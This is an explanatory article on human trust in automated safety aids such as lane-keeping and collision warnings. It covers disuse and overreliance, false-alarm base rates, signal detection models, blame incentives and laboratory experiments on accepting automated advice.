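# The problem of first-person trust: why people fail to use AI safety aids properly

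## What the problem is

A safety aid is an automated system that warns, advises or acts to prevent harm while a person stays in charge of the task. Examples include lane-keeping systems in cars, drug alerts in hospitals and collision warnings in cockpits. An aid can do well in every test and still fail to protect anyone if its user ignores it, fights it or switches it off. Users and their employers often cannot tell beforehand how well the users will work with a new aid.

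A lane-keeping aid briefly steers a car back when it nears the edge of its lane. A driver on a country road, for example, moves out towards the centre line, without indicating, to give a cyclist more room. The aid detects the line and turns the wheel back towards the cyclist. The driver pulls against it, passes safely, and switches the aid off that evening. Some weeks later the same driver, tired and on a motorway at night, drifts towards the verge, and the car doesn't steer back because the aid is still off.

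The driver made the right decision on the country road but probably the wrong one in the menu. Part of the trouble is timing. Princeton University's *AI Co-Drivers Shouldn’t Drive You Off the Track*, an article about assistance for racing drivers, describes systems that leave the human in full control until the car is about to cross a safety boundary, then override the human completely. Such a late correction can feel abrupt even when it is right.

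### Three judgements about one aid

A driver's decision to switch off a safety aid draws on three judgements: whether the aid is good, whether they drive well without it, and whether they will use it well.

In *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) call a person's estimate of the aid's performance "trust in aid" and their estimate of their own unaided performance "trust in self", which most later writers call self-confidence. In their account, people compare the two and use the aid if they rate it higher than themselves. Improving an aid therefore doesn't increase its use until users believe that it outperforms them.

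Both estimates can be wrong. Dzindolet and colleagues expect people to overrate their own performance, as they do in many other settings. Before people have used an aid, they have little besides stereotypes to judge it by. In one of the team's experiments, participants were about to look for camouflaged soldiers in 200 photographs, with help from either a computer or another person's answers. Although the instructions warned them that the help was imperfect, they expected only about 14 errors from the computer, compared with about 46 from the person. Someone who expects an aid to be nearly perfect can lose a lot of trust in it when it makes a mistake, such as steering towards a cyclist.

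Neither estimate covers what happens when person and aid work together. Dzindolet and colleagues cite a 1985 analysis of monitoring tasks by Sorkin and Woods, in which the alarm setting that worked best for the machine alone did not work best for the machine and its operator combined. Likewise, a lane-keeping aid may beat an unaided driver on average and still do little for a driver who resists every correction or stops watching the road. So drivers also have to predict how well they will use the aid, often without ever having tried it. They cannot learn this from crash statistics, which average over thousands of other people.

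The nearest established term is self-efficacy in using automation, meaning confidence in one's ability to use it effectively. According to *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a review of research on trust, people with more of this confidence tend to trust automated systems more and to be more willing to use them. Self-efficacy therefore helps predict who will switch an aid on, but it is a much weaker predictor of who will use it well, because people's confidence may not match their skill. *The Interplay Between Driver Dynamic Trust and Their Self-Confidence in Monitoring Automation* (2025) makes the distinction the problem requires. It treats drivers' moment-to-moment trust in a vehicle's automation as separate from their confidence in their own monitoring of it, and relates the two.

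"First-person trust" is an uncommon term with no settled definition. The working definition here is a user's judgement, from their own position, of whether they can depend on an aid and on their own ability to use it.

People in that position consider things that an outside evaluator would leave out. In another experiment that Dzindolet and colleagues describe, students chose whether a reward should depend on their own answers or on the aid's, and then explained their choice. Nine of those with an automated aid, about 17%, justified relying on themselves by citing something like a moral duty. One wrote that it seemed more "fair". Better accuracy figures for the aid might not have changed those nine students' choices.

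### Two questions that sound similar

Philosophers have long argued over whether people can trust a machine at all. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard objection that real trust requires a trustee capable of good will or commitment, so people can rely on a machine, much as they rely on a chair, but cannot trust it. The paper replies that people treat AI systems as trustable anyway. In one study, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". The dispute changes very little for the driver on the country road, who still has to decide whether to leave the aid on.

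Buechner (2025), in *Some Circumstances Under Which It Is Rational … Not to Trust Artificial Agents*, uses the phrase "first-person" in this older debate. Buechner argues that artificial agents have no self and cannot properly understand the words "I" and "me". Such an agent could understand that someone has entrusted a task to a certain agent, but could not know that it is that agent. Buechner concludes that people sometimes have good reason not to trust it. In first-person trust, "first-person" refers to the user's viewpoint rather than one that the machine lacks.

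Public or regulatory acceptance is also different from first-person trust. A regulator can judge an aid by whether crashes fall across all the cars that have it, and can reasonably approve one that many drivers never learn to use. Everett and colleagues discuss the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, which require a system to be lawful, ethical and robust. Engineers can work towards all three, but Everett and colleagues point out that engineers cannot build in the user's trust, because users infer trustworthiness from limited cues and may infer it wrongly.

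### Use, disuse and overreliance

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) defined the terms that most of the field still uses. Use is voluntarily turning automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which shows up as poor monitoring or biased decisions. "Overreliance" is the better word, since "misuse" suggests bad intent and these users have none. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation. Abuse, which applies to designers and managers, is automating a function without regard for how it affects the people who must work with it. Abuse can lead to both disuse and overreliance.

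*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each kind of failure by users. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the controllers' potential benefit.

According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and many occur because designers ignored the base rate, which is how often the danger occurs. If the danger is rare, most alarms from even a sensitive detector will be false. The related term "nuisance alert" also covers alerts that are correct but of no use to the person who gets them, such as a warning about a hazard the driver is already braking for.

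"Underuse" needs a standard, because not every unused aid is underused. Dzindolet and colleagues define disuse as failing to rely on an aid when a rational decision maker would, because relying on it would maximise gains or minimise losses. Overreliance is depending on the aid when ignoring it would have served better. By this standard, the driver who pulled against the wheel beside the cyclist was not disusing the aid. Switching it off for good was disuse only if leaving it on would have made the driver's outcomes better overall, including the effects of unwanted corrections.

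Warnings call for a finer distinction, because a silent alarm also carries information. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the relation between reliance and compliance in an aided visual scanning task*, define compliance as the tendency to act when an alert tells one to, and reliance as the tendency to refrain from acting while no alert comes. Think of a blind-spot lamp on a door mirror. A driver who stays in lane when it lights up is complying, and one who changes lanes without looking because it is dark is relying. The same person can ignore the lamp when it is lit and lean on it when it is dark, which is overreliance and disuse of a single device. (Outside research on alarms, "reliance" usually just means depending on an aid.)

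### Trust and its calibration

For Lee and See, trust is a person's attitude that someone or something will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could come to harm. In their model, beliefs about an aid shape this attitude, the attitude shapes the intention to rely on the aid, and the intention becomes behaviour only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an aid but not use it because there is no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Everett and colleagues report that some people say they trust an AI system but do not use it, while others call one untrustworthy but still change their judgements on its advice. A survey of drivers' trust is therefore weak evidence about what those drivers do on the road.

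Whether people use an aid depends on their self-confidence as well as their trust in the aid. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) cites a 1994 finding by Lee and Moray that operators did not use automation when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can really do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. The idea extends naturally to self-confidence, which can also run above or below actual skill. Two further terms of theirs describe how finely trust tracks capability:

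- Resolution is how far trust changes when capability changes. If an aid goes from poor to excellent and a driver's trust barely moves, resolution is low.
- Specificity is how far trust attaches to particular functions or modes. A driver who trusts the emergency braking and doubts the lane-keeping has more specific trust than one who thinks "the electronics" are rubbish.

The driver's trust was not specific enough. After one bad correction on a narrow road, the driver distrusted the aid everywhere, including on motorways. Raising or lowering trust across the board would not fix this. Visser and colleagues point out that reducing trust to prevent overreliance also reduces reliance where it is appropriate. Users need to be able to recognise the cases in which the system is wrong.

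### From warnings to partial automation

Driver assistance comes in several forms, and refusing it means something different in each.

| Form | What the car does | What the driver must do | How a driver refuses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Beeps, flashes or vibrates | Judge the warning and act | Ignores or mutes it |
| Brief intervention, such as a lane-keeping aid | Steers or brakes for a moment | Drive, and allow corrections that are right | Resists it or switches it off |
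| Partial automation that switches off when the driver steers | Steers and controls speed continuously | Watch the road and be ready to take over | Leaves it off, or ends it by steering |
| Partial automation with cooperative steering | The same, and stays on while the driver also steers | Watch the road, and steer when needed | Leaves it off |

The engineering society SAE grades driving automation from Level 0, fully manual, to Level 5, fully autonomous, with partial automation at Level 2. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026) explains that a Level 2 car can control steering and acceleration at the same time, but the driver must monitor the road continuously and be ready to intervene at any moment. The table divides partial automation into two kinds, following *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) from the Insurance Institute for Highway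 Safety (IIHS), an American research body.

*Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, a British government evidence review, found that drivers had a limited understanding of their responsibilities and overestimated what the systems could do. The consequences can be fatal. Suryana, Nordhoff and Calvert point to deadly collisions involving Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise in which neither the driver nor the system responded adequately to a visible obstacle.

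In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that engineers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. Meanwhile, the operator loses the skills needed to take over because they go unpractised. She also knew of a plant where operators on the night shift switched the process to manual unless managers were present.

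### Why a count of overrides is not a count of errors

A user overrides an aid by acting against what it advises or does in a particular case, and disengages it by switching it off or doing something that causes it to switch off. Both are easy to log, so an organisation may be tempted to use the log to measure how badly its people use the aid.

An AI safety aid may be wrong. Toyota was testing software that could take control from a driver in dangerous moments. In MIT Technology Review's *Toyota Tests Backseat-Driver Software That Could Take Control in Dangerous Moments*, the automated-driving researcher Steven Shladover warned that such a system might intervene when the driver had read the situation correctly. He said such mistakes would undermine trust and could even lead to new kinds of accident.

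Suppose a fleet's drivers resist 40 of every 100 steering corrections. If all 100 corrections were needed, the drivers made 40 errors. If only 38 were unnecessary, and the drivers resisted all of those plus two they needed, they made two errors. In that second case, a fleet with the same aid on the same roads whose drivers resisted nothing would have no resisted corrections in its log, but its drivers would have made 38 errors of overreliance.

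Dzindolet and colleagues could tell the two kinds of error apart because they knew which photographs contained a soldier. When participants saw the aid's answer before giving their own, they erred on 27% of the trials in which the aid was wrong and 13% of those in which it was right. A vehicle log doesn't record whether the driver was right to override the aid, so someone has to review each override and work out what would have happened if the driver had let the aid turn the wheel.

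## When refusing a good aid is reasonable: the decision models

A reviewer judging an override has to ask what a sensible person would have done with the information the user had. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, offers four reasons why such a person might refuse an aid that performs well. The danger may be so rare that most alarms are false. The aid may add little to what the user already knows. The user may be bad at working with it. Finally, other people may blame the user more for following the aid into an error than for ignoring good advice. Each reason holds only under certain conditions, which the calculations below identify. The numbers are illustrative unless a source is named.

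### Rare dangers

Suppose a collision warning has to detect a danger that arises in 1 of every 10,000 situations. It sounds in 99% of the dangerous situations (its hit rate) and in 0.1% of the safe ones (its false-alarm rate). Most engineers would be proud of it. To find the chance that an alarm is true, count the alarms over a million situations:

- 100 situations are dangerous, and the warning sounds in 99 of them.
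- 999,900 situations are safe, and the warning sounds in about 1,000 of them.
- Of the roughly 1,099 alarms, 99 are true, which is 9%.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any detector. If b is the base rate of the danger, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

chance that an alarm is true = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)

A better hit rate would barely help. Even if the warning caught every danger, only 9.1% of its alarms would be true, up from 9.0%. To make half the alarms true, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate tenfold, to about 1 in 10,000.

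*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) applied this reasoning to cars and likewise found that only a small proportion of alarms would signal a real collision. It also noted that experience with other technologies suggests drivers dislike false warnings.

But the base rate depends on where the aid operates. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* makes this point about medical tests. Doctors usually test people with symptoms, who are much more likely than the general population to have the disease, so a positive result is more likely to be true. Likewise, if danger arises in 1 of every 100 situations on a crowded street, 91% of the same collision warning's alarms will be true. A driver who has learned on empty roads that the alarm is usually false therefore knows very little about how reliable it is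 on a crowded street.

A 9% chance of danger doesn't justify ignoring an alarm. The warning has raised that chance about 900-fold. With about ten false alarms for every true one, a driver should respond if ignoring a real danger would do more than ten times as much harm as responding to a false alarm. A glance at the road ahead easily meets that test, but braking hard with a lorry close behind may not.

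In *Evaluation of Two Stage Crash Warning System on Inner City Busses*, Nadler, Young and Fisher modeled the expected cost of three settings for an alarm that warns bus drivers about pedestrians. They assumed that a bus meets ten real threats in 100 miles and that hitting a pedestrian costs $2 million. They also assumed that a driver hits a pedestrian in 0.1% of cases after a correct alarm, 10% after a missed threat and 1% after a false alarm. To calculate the expected cost, they multiplied the number of each type of event by its chance of a strike and by the cost of a strike.

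| Alarm setting | Correct alarms | Missed threats | False alarms | Expected cost per 100 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least sensitive | 8 | 2 | 2 | $456,000 |
| Middle | 9 | 1 | 3 | $278,000 |
| Most sensitive | 9.9 | 0.1 | 20 | $439,800 |

Nadler and colleagues point out that a system with few enough false alarms may miss so many threats that drivers do better without it, in which case "a rational driver would disengage it". Suppose a bus driver with no warning system would hit a pedestrian in 2% of the ten threats. The expected cost would be $400,000, which is less than with the least or the most sensitive setting but more than with the middle one. Whether the driver is right to refuse the system can therefore depend on its setting, even when the sensors are the same.

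The ranking of the settings depends heavily on the assumption that a false alarm is ten times as likely as a correct one to end in a strike. If both kinds of alarm ended in a strike 0.1% of the time, the most sensitive setting would be by far the cheapest, at about $80,000. An engineer and a bus driver can therefore both calculate correctly and still disagree about the best setting, perhaps because they have different beliefs about how a false alarm affects someone's driving.

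### Compliance and reliance

Drivers also have to decide what to do when the warning is silent. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* introduced the distinction between compliance, which is acting on an alarm, and reliance, which is taking no action during silence. In this analysis, compliance should depend only on the chance that an alarm is true, and reliance only on the chance that silence means safety.

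These two chances can be very different. In the collision-warning example, 91% of alarms are false, but only about one in a million silent situations contains a danger, so a sensible driver would doubt an alarm and trust silence. False alarms are therefore a reason only to comply less with alarms, and misses are a reason only to rely less on silence. A danger that the system once missed does not justify ignoring its alarms.

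A more sensitive warning system misses fewer dangers but gives more false alarms, so its users have reason to rely more on its silence and comply less with its alarms. Designers usually try hardest to avoid misses, so most warning systems are prone to false alarms.

A driver who trusts the aid's silence may stop looking. Nadler and colleagues suggest that drivers become complacent when a system rarely gives false alarms, and are then more likely to hit a pedestrian it misses. They cite an experiment by Bliss and Acton in which drivers whose alarms were false half the time crashed less than those who had 25% false alarms or none. Nadler and colleagues presume that the drivers with more false alarms were paying more attention. If so, the chance of a crash after a miss depends on how much the driver trusts the aid, and the sensor's error rates alone aren't enough to work out how much harm an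 alarm setting will cause.

Bayes' rule also groups together alarms that drivers experience differently. Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, define a false alarm as one that seems random to the driver and corresponds to no threat. An unnecessary alarm occurs in a situation that the system's algorithm classes as hazardous but the driver does not, such as when a pedestrian walks towards the kerb and then stops. Both are nuisance alerts, but the driver can see what triggered an unnecessary alarm, and it shows that the sensor can detect pedestrians. A false alarm suggests that the sensor sometimes detects things that aren't there.

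Lees and Lee found that drivers in a simulator trusted their system more, and braked more in a critical situation, if it had previously given unnecessary alarms than if it had given false ones. Nadler and colleagues therefore group unnecessary warnings with correct ones. A driver who counts every alarm not followed by a collision as a fault will overestimate the case for switching the system off.

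### What an aid adds to the user's own judgement

People who receive a warning usually have some idea of the danger already. A driver can see the road, and a radiologist can see the scan. The value of the aid depends on how much it adds to what they already know.

In signal detection theory, d′ ("d-prime") measures how well a person or machine can tell a signal from background noise. A driver, for example, might give every situation a score for how dangerous it looks. Dangerous situations score higher on average than safe ones, but the two sets of scores overlap. d′ is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. Someone with a d′ of 0 is guessing, and someone with a d′ of 5 is almost never wrong.

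Suppose the driver has a d′ of 1 and the aid a d′ of 2. If danger and safety are equally common and neither judge leans towards one answer, the driver is right 69% of the time and the aid 84%. The best result they can reach together follows in three steps:

1. Multiply the driver's score by a weight w1 and the aid's by a weight w2, and add them.
2. The distance between the averages is now w1d1 + w2d2, where d1 and d2 are the two d′ values. If the driver and the aid make errors independently, the standard deviation is √(w1² + w2²).
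3. Dividing the distance by the standard deviation gives the pair's d′, which is largest when each weight is proportional to that judge's own d′. It then equals √(d1² + d2²).

For the driver and the aid, the combined d′ is √(1 + 4), or 2.24, and the pair is right 87% of the time, only three percentage points more than the aid alone. In *A tutorial on cue combination and Signal Detection Theory*, Jones (2016) calculates that a second source half as good as the first can raise d′ by at most 12%.

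Even this small gain requires weighting the two scores correctly. If the driver gives their own score twice the weight of the aid's, the pair's d′ falls to 1.79 and their joint decisions are right 81% of the time. The driver would then do better by always following the aid, even though their own judgement contains useful information.

Many aids give only a yes or a no, so the user has no score to average. The user's best strategy, which researchers call the contingent criterion, is to require less evidence of danger after an alarm and more after silence. The driver would then be right about 85% of the time, according to the formulas in *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*. They would override the aid in only about 3 of every 100 cases, when their own evidence against it was very strong, and would be right in about 60% of those. A driver as good as the aid, with a d′ of 2, should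 override it in about 12 of every 100 cases.

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, set out seven ways in which people might combine an aid's judgement with their own. Applying their formulas to the driver with a d′ of 1 and the aid with a d′ of 2 gives these results:

| Strategy | What the user does | Correct decisions in 100 |
|---|---|---|
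| Optimal weighting | Averages the two scores, weighted by quality | 87 |
| Uniform weighting | Averages the two scores equally | 86 |
| Contingent criterion | Shifts their own standard of evidence after each yes or no | 85 |
| Best decides | Always follows the better judge, here the aid | 84 |
| Probability matching | Follows the aid in a random 84% of cases, because it is right that often | 82 |
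| Coin flip | Tosses a coin whenever the two disagree | 77 |
| Either one | Assumes danger if either judge reports it | 77 |

A user who ignores the aid altogether gets 69. In Bartlett and McCarley's own experiments, participants came closest to the two least efficient strategies.

The top four strategies differ by only three correct answers in 100, so users will struggle to learn from experience which works best. Jones calculates that an experimenter would need at least 400 trials from one person to tell whether they were using one source or judging two sources separately. Drivers don't face 400 emergencies, and after most alarms they never find out what would have happened if they had responded differently.

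Jones also notes that attending to a second source takes effort and may confuse people, so a rational person might use only one. This is a good reason to ignore an aid only if the person is more accurate than the aid. If the driver has a d′ of 2 and the aid has a d′ of 1, ignoring the aid loses the driver at most three correct answers in 100, and the driver may reasonably decide that they aren't worth the distraction. If the aid is more accurate, the same argument favors following the aid without also weighing one's own judgment.

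### Shared errors

The sum-of-squares formula assumes that the driver and the aid make errors independently. Often they won't, because fog that hides a pedestrian from the driver may also hide the pedestrian from the camera. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the best d′ that the pair can reach is

√((d1² + d2² − 2ρd1d2) / (1 − ρ²))

For the driver with a d′ of 1 and the aid with a d′ of 2, a correlation of 0.25 lowers the pair's d′ from 2.24 to 2.07. At 0.5, the pair's d′ is 2.00, the same as the aid's alone, so the driver adds nothing. A negative correlation helps because the driver and the aid each tend to be right when the other is wrong. At −0.5, the pair's d′ is 3.06, and the pair is right about 94% of the time.

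So the most accurate aid isn't always the most useful one. A driver with a d′ of 2 would reach 2.5 with an aid whose d′ is 1.5 and whose errors are independent of the driver's. With an aid whose d′ is 2 but whose errors correlate with the driver's at 0.5, the driver would reach 2.31. An experienced driver who says an aid "only tells me what I can already see" may be describing a high correlation between the aid's errors and their own.

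Users can also end up worse off if they overlook the overlap between an AI system's evidence and their own. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies people who make this mistake and treat the system's advice as independent. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 10% chance of a disease, and a test result raises this to 50%. An AI system given only the same test result also reports that the disease is likely. If the doctor counts this as fresh evidence of equal strength, their estimate rises to 90%, and they may begin a treatment that the single test doesn't justify.

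Amin and colleagues split the effect of advice into two parts. One is the value of what the AI system adds to the person's knowledge, if the person used it perfectly. The other is a penalty for using it imperfectly. Advice makes decisions worse when the penalty is larger than the added value. For people who double-count in this way, the outcome depends on the overlap:

- If the overlap is small, people benefit from the advice despite their mistake.
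- At intermediate overlap, a weak AI system makes them worse, and they are better off without it until it becomes good enough.
- If the overlap is large, advice is never the best arrangement. Either the person or the AI system should decide alone.

A doctor who double-counts the evidence they share with an accurate system, and can't stop doing so, therefore has a good reason to refuse its advice. That reason disappears if the doctor can learn to discount the shared evidence, because someone who combines information correctly never expects to do worse by getting more of it.

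Learning to discount it requires knowing how large the overlap is. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) examines what a decision maker can safely do without knowing exactly how the AI system's signal relates to the truth. This uncertainty greatly shrinks the range of cases in which the signal is sure to help. A guaranteed improvement is still possible if the person's errors are negatively correlated with the system's. If the errors are positively correlated, the person can safely use less of what the system adds.

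### Uncertain skill with the aid

Whether a driver should accept an aid also depends on how well they will use it.

Let p0 be a driver's risk of a crash without the aid, p1 the risk if they use it well and p2 the risk if they use it badly. Suppose that p1 < p0 < p2, so that the aid protects a good user and endangers a bad one, such as a driver who stops watching the road. If q is the chance of using it well, the driver's expected risk with the aid is

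q × p1 + (1 − q) × p2

The driver should accept the aid if this is lower than p0, which works out as

q > (p2 − p0) / (p2 − p1)

Suppose the risks are 10 crashes per million trips without the aid, 6 with good use and 12 with bad use. The threshold is then 2/6, so the driver should accept the aid if they have more than a one-in-three chance of using it well. If bad use leads to 30 crashes per million trips instead of 12, the threshold rises to 20/24, or five in six. A test that used only skilled drivers would not reveal this difference, because the crash rate with good use is the same in both cases.

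The threshold also depends on the type of aid. A driver who ignores a warning lamp is about as safe as one who has no lamp, so p2 is about equal to p0 and the threshold is close to zero. Any chance of using the lamp well then justifies leaving it on, as long as it doesn't distract the driver or lead them to stop checking the mirror. Refusing partial automation is easier to justify, because a driver who fails to supervise it may be in more danger than one who steers unaided.

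A regulator can be right to approve an aid that some drivers would be right to refuse. Suppose that 70% of drivers always use the aid well and have 6 crashes per million trips, while 30% always use it badly and have 12. The average is 7.8, well below the 10 crashes without the aid, so the regulator should approve it, even though the 30% would be safer without it. A driver who doesn't know which group they are in should assume a 70% chance of being a good user and accept the aid. Refusing it is reasonable only if they have evidence that they are likely to use it badly.

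Most users rarely have that evidence or know q. But not knowing q isn't in itself a reason to refuse. Expected risk changes in proportion to q, so for a single decision only the driver's best estimate matters. A driver who puts q at one half, for lack of a better estimate, should accept the aid if bad use means 12 crashes per million trips and refuse it if bad use means 30. A driver who wants to be certain of not making things worse will refuse unless even their lowest plausible estimate of q is above the threshold.

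The formula leaves out the improvement that comes with practice. Suppose a beginner has a 20% chance of using the aid well, and practice raises this to 80%. If bad use leads to 12 crashes per million trips, the beginner's expected risk is 10.8 crashes per million trips, slightly worse than without the aid, and the practised driver's is 7.2. About 290 skilled trips then offset the extra risk of 1,000 practice trips. So a driver may be right to refuse the aid for one trip but wrong to switch it off permanently. This argument fails if practice doesn't improve the driver, or if a beginner's mistakes are so dangerous that nobody should practise on a public road.

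### Unequal blame

Everything above assumes that the user wants only to prevent harm. Bartlett and McCarley's formula for the contingent criterion likewise treats both kinds of error as equally bad. For people at work, one error may have worse consequences than the other, because a manager, a court or their own conscience may judge it more harshly.

Suppose a wrong decision does 10 units of harm, whether the user followed a wrong aid or ignored a right one, and that the user cares about this harm. The employer adds a penalty of 30 units for following a wrong aid and no penalty for ignoring a right one. If r is the chance that the aid is right in a particular case, the user's expected cost is

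- (1 − r) × 40 for following the aid
- r × 10 for ignoring it

The user does better by following the aid only if r, the chance that the aid is right, is above 0.8. Without the penalty, the threshold would be 0.5. When r is between 0.5 and 0.8, ignoring the aid protects the user but causes more harm. For example, if the aid has a 70% chance of being right in each of 100 cases, a user who follows it makes about 30 errors and personally loses 1,200 units, while a user who ignores it makes about 70 errors and loses 700.

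The problem gets worse if the user doesn't feel the full harm. If only a tenth of it matters to them, they will follow the aid only when it is about 97% likely to be right.

If the employer instead punished only users who ignore an aid that is right, the threshold would fall to 0.2, and users would follow the aid even when it is more likely to be wrong than right. Equal penalties for the two errors, whatever their size, would return the threshold to 0.5. To apply them, the employer must be able to recognise both errors and must not excuse either one because the aid was present.

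Blame can also come from the user's own conscience. Some students in the experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues felt a moral duty to rely on their own answers. People who would feel worse about an error made on a machine's advice than about one made alone in effect impose a larger penalty on themselves for the first kind of error.

Braking and not braking can have unequal consequences for a bus driver without anyone intending it. Nadler and colleagues point out that a driver who brakes hard for a false alarm may injure passengers, especially standing ones. If the driver ignores a false alarm, nothing happens and nobody asks about it. A driver may brake hard for many false alarms, or hear of colleagues doing so, before ever getting an alarm that would have saved a life. The driver's reluctance to brake then partly reflects real harm to passengers and may partly reflect fear of complaints,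 which is the only part that distorts the decision.

Refusing an aid because of unequal blame is reasonable in a narrower sense than refusing one because its alarms are nearly always false. A driver who ignores a burdensome, unreliable alarm reduces the total harm, so everyone should want them to do it. A user who ignores good advice for fear of punishment protects themselves but increases the total harm. An outsider would call this disuse and might blame the user, but the employer who set the penalties could prevent it more easily. Who should answer for such errors is a question for law and employers' policies.

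### Refusals that these models don't support

Someone who dislikes an aid can use these models to make any refusal look rational by choosing the values after the event, because outsiders can't observe a driver's q or how much blame a nurse expects. But the models also predict that people will refuse less often as the aid improves, as danger becomes more common, as their own skill with the aid grows, as penalties become more equal, and when responding takes little time or effort. If people refuse more often under these conditions, their behaviour needs a different explanation.

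We can tell without an experiment that some common behaviour fails this test. One example is the driver who switched off the lane-keeping aid after a single bad correction beside a cyclist. If the car lets drivers turn the aid off for one journey, none of the four models supports switching it off permanently, though a driver who can only turn it off permanently has a better case for doing so.

Losing all faith in an aid after a single error is also hard to defend, at least for an experienced user. Someone who has seen an aid give 95 right answers and 5 wrong ones should lower their estimate of its reliability from 95% to about 94% after one more mistake. A sharper loss of trust can be reasonable for a new user, who has less evidence. If their initial confidence carries only as much weight as ten observations, the same mistake should lower their estimate from 95% to about 86%.

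The models also don't support overriding an aid more or less at random. In the example with a driver's d′ of 1 and an aid's d′ of 2, the ideal user overrides a yes-or-no aid in about 3 of 100 cases. A driver who tosses a coin at every disagreement overrides it in about 18, and would do better never to override it. So if people who are worse than the aid often override it, that is a sign of disuse, unless unequal blame or the trouble caused by false alarms explains it.

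Under the decision models, following useless warnings isn't reasonable either. In the experiment in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students used a warning indicator to help them judge whether a signal was present. They partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but kept responding to invalid ones throughout. According to Meyer's analysis, they should have stopped complying with warnings that carried no information. People who under-use good aids and over-use worthless ones are adjusting too little to the quality of the aid, which caution alone doesn't explain.

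*Leaving money on the table* gives the clearest evidence that not all disuse of a good aid is reasonable. In an experiment with 127 participants, the researchers varied the reliability of a diagnostic aid and the difficulty of the task, and compared people's performance with that of an ideal user. Participants always fell short of the ideal, and they fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when a sensible person would depend on the aid most. The ideal benchmark already allows for the aid's errors, so false alarms can't explain the gap. Fear of blame is an unlikely explanation in a laboratory task with no employer, and a wish to save effort should have led people to rely more on a reliable aid in a hard task. The researchers attribute the disuse to a failure to depend more on the aid as it got better or the task got harder.

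## Laboratory experiments on accepting automated advice

People who under-use a good aid may have misjudged the aid, misjudged themselves, or wanted to do the task on their own. Laboratory experiments can help separate these explanations, because researchers control how accurate the aid is and can ask participants what they believe about it.

### Trust minus self-confidence

In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray asked participants to run a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave to an automatic controller. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the procedure of Lee and Moray's 1992 study. Participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and a pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. After each trial, they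 rated their trust on a ten-point scale. Trust rose slightly while the pump was reliable and fell sharply after each fault.

Lee and Moray's 1994 paper added ratings of self-confidence in manual control. Their measure was trust minus self-confidence, so an operator who gives the automatic pump a 7 and their own manual control a 5 scores +2 and should lean towards automatic control. In outline, their model of each operator's choices was

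automatic use now = a × (automatic use on the previous trial) + b × (trust − self-confidence) + individual bias + error

where a and b are weights estimated from the data, and individual bias is an operator's standing preference for automatic or manual control. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, the dissertation that preceded the paper, reports that the model explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in how much operators used each automatic controller.

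The equation predicts operators' choices well, but trust minus self-confidence accounts for only part of that, because the equation also includes habit and individual bias, and both mattered in this task. Dzindolet and colleagues report that some operators tended to use manual control and others automatic control, and that they rarely switched during a session, even after a failure. An operator's last choice would therefore predict the next one fairly well.

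Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, tested the idea on 155 undergraduates, five of whom Patton excluded. The students had to dispatch each truck within three seconds of it filling up, while also matching package barcodes. An automated alert signaled when to dispatch and was wrong on 2 of 15 trials. After trying the task with and without the alert, the students chose whether to have it on for the next block. They made this choice twice, once with easy barcodes and once with hard ones.

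Participants who never chose the alert trusted it least, while those who chose it once or twice trusted it about equally. Self-confidence was highest among those who never chose it and lowest among those who chose it both times. Lee and Moray's measure, the gap between self-confidence and trust, also distinguished all three of Patton's groups, so it was more informative than trust alone.

Patton collected the ratings after the choices to avoid prompting participants to think about trust. The choices may therefore have influenced the ratings, since someone who has just turned down an alert has a reason to rate their own ability highly.

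The participants' self-confidence was also a poor guide to whether they needed help. They dispatched 57% of the trucks on time with hard barcodes and 63% with easy ones, but their self-confidence barely changed and they weren't significantly more likely to choose the alert. In Patton's later experiments, where participants had to identify a hostile ship, difficulty did affect use of the aid when the difference in difficulty was large enough or when participants perceived a higher workload.

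In *The effects of errors on system trust …* (De Vries, Midden and Bouwhuis, 2003), participants could plan routes themselves or leave the planning to an automated system. Patton reports that they used the system more when it was more reliable, but people who planned badly by hand were no more likely to use it than people who planned well. De Vries and colleagues also found a general bias towards relying on one's own abilities.

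The bias towards manual control doesn't appear in every task. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) repeated a 1996 pasteurisation experiment by Muir and Moray, and its participants used automatic control more than manual. The study also failed to reproduce the original finding that trust rests first on faith in the machine and only later on its dependability and predictability. The plant experiments are therefore better evidence that self-confidence matters than that people generally prefer manual control.

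### Knowing that the aid is better

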